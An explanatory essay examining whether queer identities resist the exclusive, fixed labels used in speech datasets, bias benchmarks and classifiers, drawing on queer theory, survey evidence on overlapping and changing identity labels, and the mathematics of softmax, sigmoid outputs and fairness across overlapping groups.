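# Why queer identities do not fit the exclusive labels used in language technology and bias datasets

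## What queer means and how language systems use labels

"Queer" is an English word for people whose sexuality or gender departs from what their society treats as the norm. Language software, and the datasets researchers use to check it for bias, often record identity as a label, which is a class that a dataset or model assigns to a person, a word or a text, usually from a fixed list. Some researchers argue that such labels do not fit queer identities. Queer people often use several identity words at once, change them over the years, or choose a word like "queer" because it leaves the class unspecified. How far the argument holds depends partly on which of four meanings of "queer" is meant.

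### One word, four uses

The word "queer" came into English in the sixteenth century and meant "strange". By the late nineteenth century people were using it as an insult, mostly against men they took to be effeminate or to sleep with other men, and some people still use it that way. In the late 1980s activists began to reclaim the slur by using it for themselves, and in June 1990 the group Queer Nation circulated a flyer titled "Queers Read This" at the New York Pride parade. In *Cruising Queer HCI on the DL*, a review of research on LGBTQ+ people and computing, Taylor, Simpson and colleagues (2024) note that the word still has bad connotations for some and is a rallying cry for others.

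In much current writing, "queer" is an umbrella term for sexual and gender minorities. It covers roughly the same people as "LGBTQ+", including gay men, lesbians, bisexual people, trans people (whose gender differs from the sex on their original birth record), non-binary people (who are not simply women or men) and asexual people (who feel little or no sexual attraction). "Queer" can also be an identity in its own right. A woman might call herself queer and bisexual, or just queer, perhaps because she likes that the word is vague.

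Queer theory is an academic field in which scholars question whether categories such as "woman" or "homosexual" are natural and stable. The theory applies to much more than queer people, and someone can be queer without any interest in it. But the two are easily confused. Taylor and colleagues recall that two proposed interest groups in their field, one on queer theory and the other on queer people, were asked to merge and then had trouble agreeing on what "queer" meant.

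The claim that queerness resists categories is plainly right as a description of queer theory. It is also right about some people who identify as queer, those who chose the word to avoid a narrower one. It is doubtful for "queer" as an umbrella term, because an umbrella term is itself a category, though a very wide one.

### Gender identity and sexual orientation

Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, such as woman, man, non-binary or agender (having no gender). Sexual orientation is the pattern of a person's sexual or romantic attraction, such as gay, bisexual, asexual or heterosexual. You cannot infer one from the other. A trans woman, like a cisgender woman (one who is not trans), may be straight, lesbian or asexual.

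The words people use for their identities do not separate gender from orientation as neatly as the definitions do. "Lesbian" describes whom someone is attracted to, but it also implies something about that person's own gender. Jacob Hobbs (2025), in *Theories of “Sexuality” in Natural Language Processing Bias Research*, a survey of 55 papers, points out that many orientation words depend on gender in this way. Some words, such as "queer", can refer to gender, orientation or both. Taylor and colleagues give non-binary lesbians as an example of how the two overlap. Hobbs adds Two-Spirit, an identity in Indigenous North American cultures, and hijra, a South Asian one. Specialists do not always classify such words the same way. Hobbs describes hijra as blurring the line between gender and orientation, but the glossary in *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey with Hobbs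 among its authors, defines it as a third gender.

Robin, an invented example, identifies as queer, trans and non-binary. Five years ago Robin used the word "genderqueer", which overlaps heavily with "non-binary". Robin's sense of their gender may have changed since then, or only their vocabulary. Either way, a record from five years ago would not contain the word Robin uses today.

Robin is not unusual. The Gender Census (2025) is an annual online survey, run by a volunteer, for people who do not fit wholly into "woman" or "man". Respondents can tick as many identity words as they like and type in more. Of 43,096 responses in 2025, 61.7% included "nonbinary", 56.1% "queer" and 46.5% "trans", and the average respondent gave 6.1 words. Those three shares add up to about 164%, so at least 32% of respondents chose two or more of the three words. Between 2015 and 2025, the share choosing "genderqueer"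 fell from 58.0% to 34.6%, while the share choosing "nonbinary" rose from 39.0% to 61.7%.

These figures do not show how common people like Robin are in the general population, because respondents found the survey through social media and word of mouth, and three quarters of them were 30 or younger. The trend also compares different groups of volunteers, so it shows how a community's vocabulary changed but not whether individuals changed their answers. But people whom a two-option gender question does not fit usually describe themselves with several words at once.

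### Where identity becomes a label

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that gets computers to analyse and produce human language. Its applications include translation software, speech recognition, chatbots and filters for abusive comments. One of its basic techniques is text classification, which is used in spam filters. People label a set of example texts, an algorithm finds the patterns that go with each label, and the resulting model uses those patterns to label new texts.

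The language models behind chatbots learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. That task does not require a list of genders, and a chatbot can produce the phrase "queer, trans and non-binary" without choosing among the three words. Labels mostly enter through the work people do to build and test these models, and three parts of that work matter most.

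One is data about speakers and writers. Common Voice is a large public collection of recordings that volunteers donate online, and engineers use it to build and test speech recognition. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors can describe their gender as "male/masculine", "female/feminine", "non-binary" or "transgender", but may pick only one, so Robin has to leave out something true. If Robin uses "queer" to mean their orientation, they have nowhere to record it, since speech datasets commonly record gender but rarely record other queer identities.

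Such labels are useful because researchers need them to check whether a system works worse for some groups. Sheppard and colleagues describe an earlier test on Common Voice in which every speech model performed significantly worse for speakers with the gender label "other" than for those labeled "male" or "female". The "other" group had only 8 to 86 speakers, depending on the language, so the result is preliminary.

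Labels also appear in bias benchmarks, which are sets of test items for measuring whether a model treats social groups differently. Here each label belongs to a word or phrase. *Unequal Voices* (2025), for example, uses prompts with a blank in them. One prompt tells the model that it is a person talking to an HR manager about a problem at work, and the blank describes that person with a phrase such as "trans woman" or "man". Each phrase belongs to one of three groups: QUEER, which includes "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender"; phrases such as "cis man" that mark someone as not queer; and phrases such as "man" or "person" that specify neither.

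With that design, nobody has to decide whether a word is about gender or orientation. Many other benchmarks require that decision because they sort words by demographic axes such as "gender and sex" and "sexual orientation", and "queer" could plausibly fit under either. Hobbs accepts that a single broad group can support valid conclusions about bias against queer people in general, but it may give no information about any particular identity. If a model treated Robin's "non-binary" much worse than "gay", an average over the whole group could hide the difference.

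The third place is the cleaning of training text. Developers collect huge amounts of text from the web and try to remove spam, pornography and abuse before training a model on it. Some use a blocklist, removing any document that contains a word on the list. Others use a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how insulting or harmful text appears. Weber and colleagues cite several studies in which classifiers mistook "gay", "trans" or "queer" for signs of toxicity in neutral or even positive sentences. They also report that more carefully curated collections can underrepresent queer text or filter it out for fear of giving offence. A filter might therefore remove Robin's blog post about a pleasant weekend because of the words Robin uses for themself.

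In this last case, the label applies to a document, and the classes are "keep" and "remove", which exclude each other. If Robin's post is removed, the rule that sorted it is at fault, and a longer or more flexible list of identities would not by itself restore the post.

### Hobbs's claim and its four parts

Hobbs writes that "queer" is "inherently anti-categorical and fluid", which puts it in tension with NLP systems that "require immutable and mutually exclusive categories". "Anti-categorical", a term rooted in queer theory, means resistant to being categorized at all. Immutable categories never change, and nothing can belong to two mutually exclusive categories at once. Hobbs adds that AI systems often mark queer identities as "dirty data" and discard them.

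Parts of Hobbs's claim are older. *Rebuilding Trust* (2021), from the organisation Queer in AI, objected to software that tries to detect people's gender because it treats gender as an "immutable, discrete quantity". Hobbs makes a broader claim, about NLP systems in general, and uses the word "require". For this, Hobbs relies on *Queer AI* (Klipphahn-Karge, Koster and Morais dos Santos Bruss, 2024), the introduction to a volume of essays. It contrasts a queer theory that "refuses categorisation" with an AI that must make "concrete classifications based on concrete data" to function. Even if that is right, it supports only part of Hobbs's claim, because concrete classes can overlap and their owners can revise them later.

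Hobbs credits the remark about dirty data to Nishant Shah (2023). *I spy, with my little AI* argues that technology companies and governments cast queerness as contamination to make AI look clean by comparison. Shah draws on theory and on cases, such as an Uber identity check that locked out trans drivers because its face recognition could not handle changes in their faces. That case shows a serious harm, but it does not measure how many records were deleted from a dataset. Hobbs gives one direct example of deletion, a benchmark whose makers left out the word "queer".

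The passage also shifts from discussing a word to discussing people, starting with the difficulty of classifying "queer" and ending with the discarding of queer identities. A benchmark can drop the word while a survey keeps everyone who uses it, or the reverse.

So the claim is easier to assess in pieces:

1. The classes exclude each other, so that at most one can apply. Robin is a counterexample wherever "transgender" and "non-binary" are rival options. So are real speakers: Sheppard and colleagues point to a collection of 20 masculine-identifying voices in which participants' descriptions of themselves combined trans, non-binary and masculine identities.
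2. The classes cover everyone, so that at least one always applies. Hobbs's sentence leaves this assumption unstated, but later in the paper Hobbs argues that any supposedly comprehensive list of identity words will miss less common sexualities, and those that nobody can categorise.
3. The classes do not change. This can fail because a person moves, as Robin did, or because the list does. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025), a paper on fairness in machine learning, gives an example of the latter from race, the 1997 decision to split a US census category into "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander". It concludes that researchers may have to collect group labels again as time and context change.
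4. Whatever fails to fit is discarded. This one is about what people do with a misfit. They might delete Robin's record, but they might also move it into a neighbouring class or leave the gender field blank, and those choices lose different things.

A form can address one of the four without addressing the others. If it lets Robin tick several boxes, its labels are no longer exclusive, but it may still lack a word Robin wants. An "other" box includes everyone but records almost nothing about the people who tick it. Recording a date with each answer helps when someone's label changes, but not when several labels apply at once.

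Each part can also be read as a weaker claim, that language systems do work this way, or a stronger one, that they have to. The Common Voice options support only the weaker claim. Edinburgh Accents, a speech dataset of 122 speakers in Sheppard and colleagues' audit, is evidence against the stronger one. It let people describe their gender in their own words, so collecting the answers evidently did not require exclusive options. It is harder to say whether an engineer who wants a separate error rate for each gender must then sort those answers into exclusive classes, because that depends on what the calculation requires.

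## Why queer identities do not divide into fixed and separate classes

Scholars were debating whether sexual identities form real and separate classes decades before bias benchmarks existed. Researchers who write about queer people and AI draw heavily on that debate, but they state some of its claims more strongly than the original scholars did.

### Foucault, Butler and McCall

The historical part of the argument comes from the first volume of the French philosopher Michel Foucault's *The History of Sexuality* (1976). European law had long punished sodomy as an act that anyone might commit, and committing it did not make someone a particular kind of person. Foucault argued that nineteenth-century doctors turned "the homosexual" into a type, with a characteristic childhood, body and temperament, and he dated the change to an 1870 article by the German psychiatrist Carl Westphal. On his account,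 doctors invented the class, but it had real effects. People whom doctors had called homosexual began to demand recognition under that name, often using the doctors' own vocabulary.

Historians dispute whether gay people first became a distinct class in 1870. London already had molly houses in the early eighteenth century, where men who desired men met and shared slang and customs, which looks much like a common identity. But the argument doesn't really depend on the date. If the class emerged at some point in history, a label such as "gay" may be wrong for someone who lived before then, or who lives somewhere that sorts people differently. The label can still be right for a man in Manchester who calls himself gay today, because a category can have a history and still describe people accurately.

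In *Gender Trouble* (1990), the American philosopher Judith Butler made a related argument that people repeat certain ways of dressing, moving and speaking for years, under social pressure, and that this repetition produces the inner gender these acts seem to express. This reverses the common assumption that someone is a woman first and acts in certain ways as a result. Butler called gender "performative" in this sense, by analogy with sentences like "I promise", where saying the words makes the promise. If Butler is right, a dataset that stores gender as a fixed attribute of a person is storing a pattern of conduct. Lu, Kay and McKee (2022) introduce this idea to machine learning practitioners in *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities*, describing identity as "a doing rather than a being".

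In *Bodies That Matter* (1993), Butler argued that gender is not like a costume that people can change whenever they like. People mostly repeat the acts that make up gender because they have to, and others punish those who get them wrong. So the theory is compatible with someone giving the same answer to a gender question for eighty years. An identity can be constructed without changing, so knowing that it is constructed does not tell you whether a label will go out of date.

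Trans writers have also raised a serious objection to the idea that repeated acts alone produce gender. In *Whipping Girl* (2007), the biologist and trans activist Julia Serano described a persistent sense of one's own sex that can conflict with everything a person has learned to do. The idea does not easily explain where that sense comes from. Butler said in a 2014 interview that some people's experience of their sex is firm and even unchangeable, which concedes the experience but leaves its cause open.

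In "The Complexity of Intersectionality" (2005), the sociologist Leslie McCall used "anticategorical" to name one of three approaches to studying inequalities of race, class and gender together. Anticategorical researchers take categories apart because they think social life is too complex for them and that drawing lines between groups helps create inequality. Intracategorical researchers look closely at one neglected group, such as Black working-class women. Intercategorical researchers provisionally use existing categories to measure inequalities between groups.

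McCall's own work on wage inequality in the United States was intercategorical. In that article, "anticategorical" refers to a way of doing research, not to a kind of person. A bias benchmark that compares groups would count as intercategorical, and its makers could use labels without claiming they are natural or permanent.

### Five properties behind the word "fluid"

Writers on queer identity and AI often use "fluid" to mean at least five different things, each of which causes a different problem for a label.

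First, several identity words can be true of one person at the same time. In *Punks, Bulldaggers, and Welfare Queens*, the political scientist Cohen (1997) quotes an anonymous manifesto that lists straight queers, bi queers and lesbian queers, among others. Its writer considered "queer" compatible even with "straight". A form that lets people choose only one of the two would make a straight queer person leave out the other.

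An identity can also involve both gender and sexuality. The anthropologist Gayle Rubin, in a 1992 essay, defined "butch" as a category of lesbian gender made out of masculine codes and symbols, so the word describes a person's gender and sexuality together. Klipphahn-Karge and colleagues describe the artist Zach Blas's *ENgendering Gender Changers*, mock plug adapters that treat "butch" as a gender, with conversions such as "MALE to BUTCH". Letting people tick several boxes does not settle where the word belongs if each box has to sit under one heading. Someone still has to decide whether "butch" goes under gender or orientation, or list it under both and risk counting it twice.

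Change over time is probably the most familiar of the five. The actor Elliot Page came out as gay in 2014. In 2020 he announced that he was trans, and wrote that he loved being trans and being queer. A record from 2014 would have the wrong gender today. Its orientation label might also be misleading, even if his attractions had not changed, because "gay" usually means attraction to women when it describes a woman and attraction to men when it describes a man.

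The identity people report can also depend on who is asking. The economists Katherine Coffman, Lucas Coffman and Keith Marzilli Ericson (2017) tested this with 2,516 American volunteers online. Some answered a direct question about whether they were heterosexual. Others saw the same item in a list of harmless statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody could tell which ones. The estimated share of people who were not heterosexual was 65% higher with the second method. Some people presumably hid their orientation when asked directly. But someone can also say "gay" to a grandparent and "queer" to friends and be honest both times, with neither answer hiding a truer one.

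The last property is refusal of labels. Some of the women whom the psychologist Lisa Diamond began interviewing in the 1990s declined any label for their sexuality. Cohen, by contrast, rejects a particular label. She says she does not consider herself a "queer" anything, but writes as one of many lesbian and gay people of color. A researcher could respect her answer by not classifying her as "queer". Diamond's unlabeled women had no correct class, unless "no label" counts as one. If the researcher leaves the field blank instead, these women can't be distinguished from people who skipped the question.

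A person can have one of these properties and none of the others. A gay man who has used the same word for himself since coming out at fifteen, with everyone he knows, may also be trans, so his labels overlap even though his identity isn't fluid in the ordinary sense. A woman who moves from "lesbian" to "bisexual" may fully accept each label while she uses it.

### How common overlap and change are

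Gender and sexual orientation categories overlap because nearly everyone can be described by both. The 2015 US Transgender Survey asked its 27,715 respondents which word best described their sexual orientation, and 21% chose "queer", 18% "pansexual", 16% "gay", "lesbian" or "same-gender-loving", 15% "straight", 14% "bisexual" and 10% "asexual". If a form lists "transgender" alongside "gay" and "straight" and allows only one answer, most of these people have to leave out either that they are trans or what their orientation is.

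It is harder to say how often people use several queer labels. Respondents to the Gender Census gave an average of 6.1 words each, but they were volunteers who were not fully described by "woman" or "man". The polling company Gallup found far less overlap in its 2024 telephone surveys of more than 14,000 American adults, who could also choose more than one label. Among those who identified as LGBTQ+, 56% said they were bisexual, 21% gay, 15% lesbian, 14% transgender and 6% something else, an average of about 1.1 labels each.

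Those shares add up to 112%. Everybody in the group had at least one of these labels, so at most about 12% can have had two or more. Some of the gap between 1.1 and 6.1 labels must come from differences in who answered. Bisexual women and gay men dominate a national sample, and many of them don't need a second label. The question also accounts for some of the gap, because Gallup's interviewers offered only a few labels, which did not include "queer" or "non-binary". People can't choose labels they aren't offered, so a short list makes overlap look rarer than it is.

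The best evidence on whether identities change comes from asking the same people again years later. The psychologists Steven Mock and Richard Eibach (2012) used a national survey that questioned 2,560 American adults twice, first at an average age of 47 and again about ten years later. Only 55 of them, or about 2%, gave a different sexual orientation the second time. One could reasonably conclude that orientation labels hardly ever change.

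But nearly everyone in the sample was heterosexual. At the start, 66 people were gay, lesbian or bisexual, and 28 of those 66 changed their answer, which is 42%. The pattern within this group was uneven:

| First answer | People | Gave a different answer ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Gay men | 21 | 2 |
| Bisexual men | 17 | 8 |
| Lesbian women | 11 | 7 |
| Bisexual women | 17 | 11 |

Because these groups are tiny, mistakes affect them more than the majority. If one in 200 of the heterosexual respondents ticked the wrong box the first time, a group of 66 would include about a dozen people who did not belong there, and most of them would appear to have changed ten years later. The 42% figure may well be too high. Still, a label that is safe to reuse for most of the population could be unsafe for the people a bias study is about, and an average over everyone would not reveal this.

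Diamond interviewed 79 young women who described themselves as lesbian, bisexual or unlabeled several times over ten years. By the end, about two thirds had changed their label at least once. The sample was small, young and not random, and it left out men, so the figure is weak evidence about queer people in general. Diamond also found that bisexuality usually seemed to be a lasting pattern of attraction to more than one gender rather than a phase on the way to something else. Some of the women changed their label while their attractions stayed roughly the same.

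Evidence suggests that trans children's gender identities tend to be stable. The psychologist Kristina Olson and colleagues (2022) followed 317 children in North America who had socially transitioned, meaning that they lived under pronouns that matched their gender identity. The children were about eight years old on average when they joined the study. Five years after transition, 94% identified as trans girls or trans boys, 3.5% as non-binary and 2.5% as cisgender, so a gender label from five years earlier would still have been right for most of them. These families supported their children and volunteered for the research, so the percentages might be different elsewhere.

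How often people change labels varies by group. Bisexual people and young women appear to do so fairly often, while middle-aged gay men seldom do. It is therefore too strong to say that queer identities in general are fluid, but sexual orientation is stable on average mainly because most people are straight.

### What stable categories are good for

People may have reasons to want labels even when the labels fit badly. In *Must Identity Movements Self-Destruct*, Gamson (1995) studied debates in lesbian and gay periodicals over whether to adopt the word "queer" and whether to include bisexual and trans people. He saw in these debates a dilemma that every identity movement faces, because fixed categories are "both the basis for oppression and the basis for political power". A movement that keeps its category also keeps the boundary that others use against its members, but dissolving the category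 makes it unclear who is making the movement's demands.

Asylum law illustrates the dilemma. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a gay man who flees persecution usually has to show that he belongs to a "particular social group". Arguing that homosexuality is a nineteenth-century invention will not help a judge much in deciding whether he does. The category also helps movements lobby legislators. *Deconstructing and Reconstructing Identity* (2018), a study of queer liberation organisations, attributes part of the mainstream gay rights movement's success to its claim to represent all LGBTQ communities. Marginalised queer people, particularly queer people of color, built a separate movement.

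Legal protection does not require the category to be fixed in every respect, though. Diamond and the legal scholar Clifford Rosky argued in 2016 that American advocates should stop basing gay rights on the idea that orientation cannot change, because the evidence for it is weak and the rights do not depend on it. Discrimination law protects people's religion, for example, both before and after they convert. Gamson himself argues, in a passage that Cohen quotes, that movements need stable identities in specific situations but not in general.

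Cohen shares the aims of queer politics but thinks that it went wrong. Queer activists of the early 1990s said they wanted to break up sexual categories, but Cohen argues that in practice many of them created a new division between queer and straight people. She points to the flyer "Queers Read This", which called straight people the enemy.

Cohen objects that this second class is a poor guide to who has power. American slave codes barred enslaved men and women from marrying. Some states banned interracial marriage until the Supreme Court struck down those laws in 1967. In the 1990s, politicians were still attacking poor single mothers, especially Black women on welfare, for how they lived and had children. These people might all count as heterosexual, yet the state treated their sexual lives as deviant. Cohen grants that heterosexuality gave even them some privilege. But a dataset with one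 column for orientation would give a heterosexual welfare recipient and a heterosexual senator the same value, and Cohen would say that it misses most of what matters about their positions.

Cohen's second objection is that moving freely between identities takes a degree of material independence that many people lack. As a Black lesbian, she finds "relative degrees of safety and security" in named communities with a history of shared resistance, although she adds that those communities exclude people too. This is testimony and political analysis, and Cohen does not measure whether richer people change labels more often. But it is enough to show that not everyone who might be called queer finds stable categories confining. Her stated aim is "the destabilization, and not the destruction or abandonment, of identity categories".

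### How the argument reaches AI

*Queer Reflections on AI*, a collection edited by Klipphahn-Karge and colleagues, applies queer theory to AI. In the introduction, the editors treat queering as a way to criticise mutually exclusive categories such as male and female. They argue that AI has to classify in order to work and gives more weight to some features of the data than to others, so it must "discriminate" in the literal sense of telling things apart. On this view, developers are mistaken to treat bias as a technical fault that more data can cure, since the harm may come from the categories they chose before they collected anything.

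The editors' best example is a story from the artist Hito Steyerl. The consulting firm Booz Allen analysed guest data from a luxury hotel chain and found many young people from the Middle East and North Africa. The company dismissed this finding as an error, or "dirty data", until someone established that it was true. The story shows that people discard accurate records that contradict their expectations. But it counts against the claim that the mathematics of classification removes misfits, because by the editors' own account the calculation was correct and analysts dismissed the result.

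The introduction makes two claims about technology that are in tension. It opens with Blas's adapters to argue that technology is open-ended and that people can remake it for other purposes. A few pages later, it describes AI as a reductive system that keeps forcing ambiguity into one norm or another. Both claims could be true if the second describes AI as companies currently build it, but that would mean companies use exclusive classes out of habit and not because they have to.

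The contributors do not all agree. Johannes Bruder starts from the premise that AI and queerness are incompatible. Sara Morais dos Santos Bruss sees AI as inaccurate and always producing more than its categories can hold, which makes it sound rather queer already. She worries that as AI gets better at handling emotion and ambiguity, it may capture the parts of queer life that used to escape it. On that view, a more accurate label would be worse than a crude one, and the logical response is to refuse the system altogether. Most of the complaints about missing boxes and forced choices instead imply a need for better labels.

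A 2026 article in *AI & Society*, "Category Trouble: AI's Queer Problem", applies the argument to particular techniques. According to Devdiscourse's summary, *Why AI systems struggle with identities that resist fixed labels*, the article starts with image recognition, where a network learns to match visual patterns to categories that people defined beforehand. If the categories are exclusive, the network assigns each ambiguous case to one of them.

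The article also extends the point to language models. These use embeddings, lists of numbers that each place a word at a point in a mathematical space, so that words used in similar ways lie close together. According to Devdiscourse, the article holds that embeddings also rely on boundaries between concepts. This is doubtful, because a point has no boundary, and "queer" can lie near both "lesbian" and "genderqueer". In current language models, the numbers for a word also depend on the sentence around it. A sharp boundary appears only when someone adds a step that has to choose between classes. Embeddings can also absorb prejudice from the text they come from, but that is a separate problem.

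The article's point about recommendation systems is stronger and closer to Foucault. A platform infers that a user belongs in some category, shows more material for that category, and treats the user's clicks as confirmation. Over time, the category may shape the person it was meant to describe. Measuring how far this happens would take data on what users do before and after a platform classifies them.

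One proposed remedy is to replace fixed labels with probabilities. This helps when the correct label is uncertain, but uncertainty about a person's identity is different from a person having several identities. If a classifier gives "lesbian" and "non-binary" a probability of 50% each, this usually means that only one label is correct and it is unclear which, whereas both are correct for a non-binary lesbian.

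### Theory, word and people

Hobbs's phrase "inherently anti-categorical" comes closest to describing queer theory accurately. It would be odd to call a theory queer theory if it treated "homosexual" as a natural kind like gold. But queer theorists mostly reject the idea that categories are natural or final, while continuing to use those categories. Butler wrote in 1991 of being willing to appear at political events as a lesbian, as long as it stayed unclear exactly what the word meant.

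The phrase is less accurate about the word "queer", because speakers use the word for different purposes. People who used it as an insult were brutally sorting others into a category. In the Generations Study, a representative sample of about 1,500 American sexual minority adults, around 6% identified as queer when they had to choose a label. Some of them may have chosen it because it is vague, but it was still a label they could pick from a list, beside "gay" and "bisexual".

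"Inherently" seems wrong as a claim about people. It describes those who reject labels on principle, but not Cohen, the trans children in Olson's study who gave the same answer for five years, or the many gay men who settle on one label for life. Nobody knows how many people reject labels on principle, partly because surveys have trouble counting people who decline to answer. The claim is also dangerous in practice, because it lets a designer leave queer people out of a dataset and blame their identities for the omission. Robin cannot answer a gender question that allows either "transgender" or "non-binary" simply because both words are true and the form accepts only one.

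## What classification and fairness formulas require of a label

Engineers mainly use identity labels to train classifiers that predict them and to compare how well a system works for people with different labels. Both tasks have a standard version that allows one label per person and a less common version that allows several.

### One label or several

A classifier works with numbers, so an engineer turns each label into a list of numbers. Suppose a model labels short self-descriptions, and its classes are "trans", "non-binary" and "man". In a one-hot label, exactly one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, so if the dataset labels Robin's description "trans", the list is (1, 0, 0). A multi-label list can have any number of 1s, so Robin's description could be labeled both "trans" and "non-binary", giving (1, 1, 0). A cisgender woman's description would be (0, 0, 0), which no one-hot label can express.

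The model reads a text and produces a score for each class, which can be any positive or negative number. Single-label classifiers normally turn these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents as the standard choice for more than two classes. If the scores are $s_1, \dots, s_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_K}}$$

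where $e$ is about 2.718. Each probability is a share of one total, so together they always add up to 1.

Say the model gives Robin's text a score of 2 for "trans", 2 for "non-binary" and 0 for "man". Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, the total is 15.78, and the probabilities are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Neither true label reaches one half, and higher scores could not put both above it, because the probabilities add up to 1.

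Multi-label classifiers usually apply a sigmoid function to each score separately:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_k}}$$

The same three scores now give 0.88, 0.88 and 0.50. These add up to 2.26, which is fine because each is the probability of a "yes" to a separate question. "Man" gets 0.50 because a sigmoid turns a score of 0 into even odds. A model trained with sigmoids could learn to give "man" a score of −3 for texts like Robin's, which becomes a probability of 0.05.

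Softmax also assumes that at least one class applies. Only the differences between scores affect the result, so scores of −5, −5 and −7 give the same 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06 as before, even though such low scores indicate little evidence for any of the three classes. Separate sigmoids would put all three below 0.01. Choosing softmax therefore builds in two parts of Hobbs's claim, that the classes exclude each other and that they cover everyone.

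Sometimes both assumptions are right. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), another textbook, introduces softmax with objects that can be a star, a galaxy or a quasar, and warns that separate yes-or-no classifiers can contradict each other. They would if they labelled one object both a star and a galaxy, but a person can be both trans and non-binary. People also seem to use softmax partly out of habit. *Mathematics of Data Science* lists medical diagnosis and document topics among its reasons for needing softmax, although a patient can have two diseases and an article can be about both politics and technology.

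Chatbots also use softmax, but the mutually exclusive options are candidates for the next piece of text, not descriptions of a person.

### What happens when the data holds one true label

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the label in the data. For softmax the usual loss is the cross-entropy,

$$L = -\sum_k t_k \log p_k$$

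where $t_k$ is the entry for class $k$ in the label. If Robin's label is (1, 0, 0), only the "trans" term survives, and the loss is −log 0.47, or about 0.76. The model can reduce it by raising the share for "trans", which has to come out of the other shares.

The push on each score is $t_k - p_k$, which is +0.53 for "trans", −0.47 for "non-binary" and −0.06 for "man". If the scores moved by exactly these amounts, the new probabilities would be 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. This one example would lower the probability of "non-binary" from 0.47 to 0.26, even though Robin is non-binary. Real training changes the model's weights, usually in smaller steps, but it pushes the scores in the same direction.

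One might expect sigmoids to fix this. They don't, unless the label changes as well. The usual loss for sigmoids adds up a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, and the push on each score is again $t_k - p_k$, this time with the sigmoid probabilities:

| Output function | Label in the data | Push on "trans" | Push on "non-binary" | Push on "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | (1, 0, 0) | +0.53 | −0.47 | −0.06 |
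| Sigmoids | (1, 0, 0) | +0.12 | −0.88 | −0.50 |
| Sigmoids | (1, 1, 0) | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.50 |

Sigmoids push the score for "non-binary" down harder than softmax does when the label is one-hot. The 0 in the label trains the model to predict that Robin is not non-binary, although we know only that Robin could pick one option and picked "trans".

*Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) describes the same problem in translation. The German sentence "Ich werde anfangen" can become "I will begin" or "I will start". If the training data contains both versions, each example treats the other's verb as wrong, so the model can't learn to give either one a high probability, whether it uses softmax or sigmoids. Likewise, if half the texts like Robin's are labelled "trans" and half "non-binary", the model's best prediction is 0.5 for each.

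To fix this, they added an output layer with sigmoids. When training it, they didn't use a word as a wrong answer if the original model rated it as a likely alternative, so the new layer wasn't trained to treat that word as either right or wrong. The resulting scores were a much better guide to translation quality. On one English-to-German test, their correlation with an automatic quality measure was 0.59, compared with 0.20 for the same model's softmax probabilities. An engineer could similarly leave "non-binary" out of the loss for Robin's label wherever the form accepted only one answer. This avoids training the model on something false, but it can't recover the answer that the form didn't collect.

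Image recognition offers a larger test of single labels applied to overlapping classes. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers, gives each photograph one of 1,000 labels. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had people recheck the labels and allowed more than one per photograph. About 29% of the photographs they re-annotated showed several objects or fitted several labels with the same meaning. Most pictures of a desktop computer, for instance, also showed a monitor, a keyboard and a desk.

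For those pictures, a model that chose at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71% of the time, because they had learned which correct label the dataset's builders tended to choose. A classifier trained on single identity labels could likewise learn whether people like Robin usually tick "trans" or "non-binary" on a particular form. This would raise its accuracy score, but the score would partly measure what it had learned about the form.

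Beyer and colleagues also replaced softmax with sigmoids while keeping the original single labels for training. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on the model and training length. The reason is less clear. *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (2021) reproduced the improvement, but it disappeared once the model also accounted for label errors, with softmax scoring 79.3% and sigmoids 79.35%. So sigmoids may have no special advantage on ImageNet, but they evidently don't reduce accuracy there either.

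### Parity gaps

A parity gap is the difference between two groups in some rate, such as the share of applicants a system accepts or the share of sentences that speech recognition software gets wrong. To calculate it, you need to know who is in each group, but the formula still works if some people are in both.

Most fairness research works with a partition, in which everyone belongs to exactly one group. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020) point out in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* that the great majority of this research has dealt with only two groups. Partitions are convenient because the groups' error rates, weighted by their shares of the population, add up to the overall error rate. When groups overlap, that sum counts some people twice. The textbook margin of error for a gap between two groups also assumes that no one belongs to both. Statisticians can correct for both problems.

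An invented test shows what a partition can hide. Each of 160 speakers reads one sentence to a speech recogniser:

| Speakers | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans, not non-binary | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Non-binary, not trans | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Both | 40 | 12 | 30% |

If the form allows both answers, there are 100 trans speakers with 18 errors and 100 non-binary speakers with 18 errors, so both groups have an error rate of 18%. If the form allows only one answer, and the 40 speakers who are both split evenly between the two options, along with their errors, each group has 80 speakers and 12 errors, a rate of 15%. The parity gap is zero in both cases. The forced choice understates both error rates and makes it impossible to find the 30% error rate among speakers who are both. A form that allows both answers keeps that information, but someone still has to calculate the rate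 for those speakers separately.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which a classifier accepts all Black men and all white women but rejects all Black women and all white men. If the four groups are equally common, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks perfectly fair when race and gender are checked separately.

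### Methods for overlapping groups

Kearns and colleagues proposed subgroup fairness as a remedy. A researcher defines a large collection of groups, each by a condition that every person either meets or doesn't, such as "trans and under 30". The method compares each group's acceptance rate with the rate for the whole population. It never compares two groups directly, so Robin can be in several of them without causing a problem.

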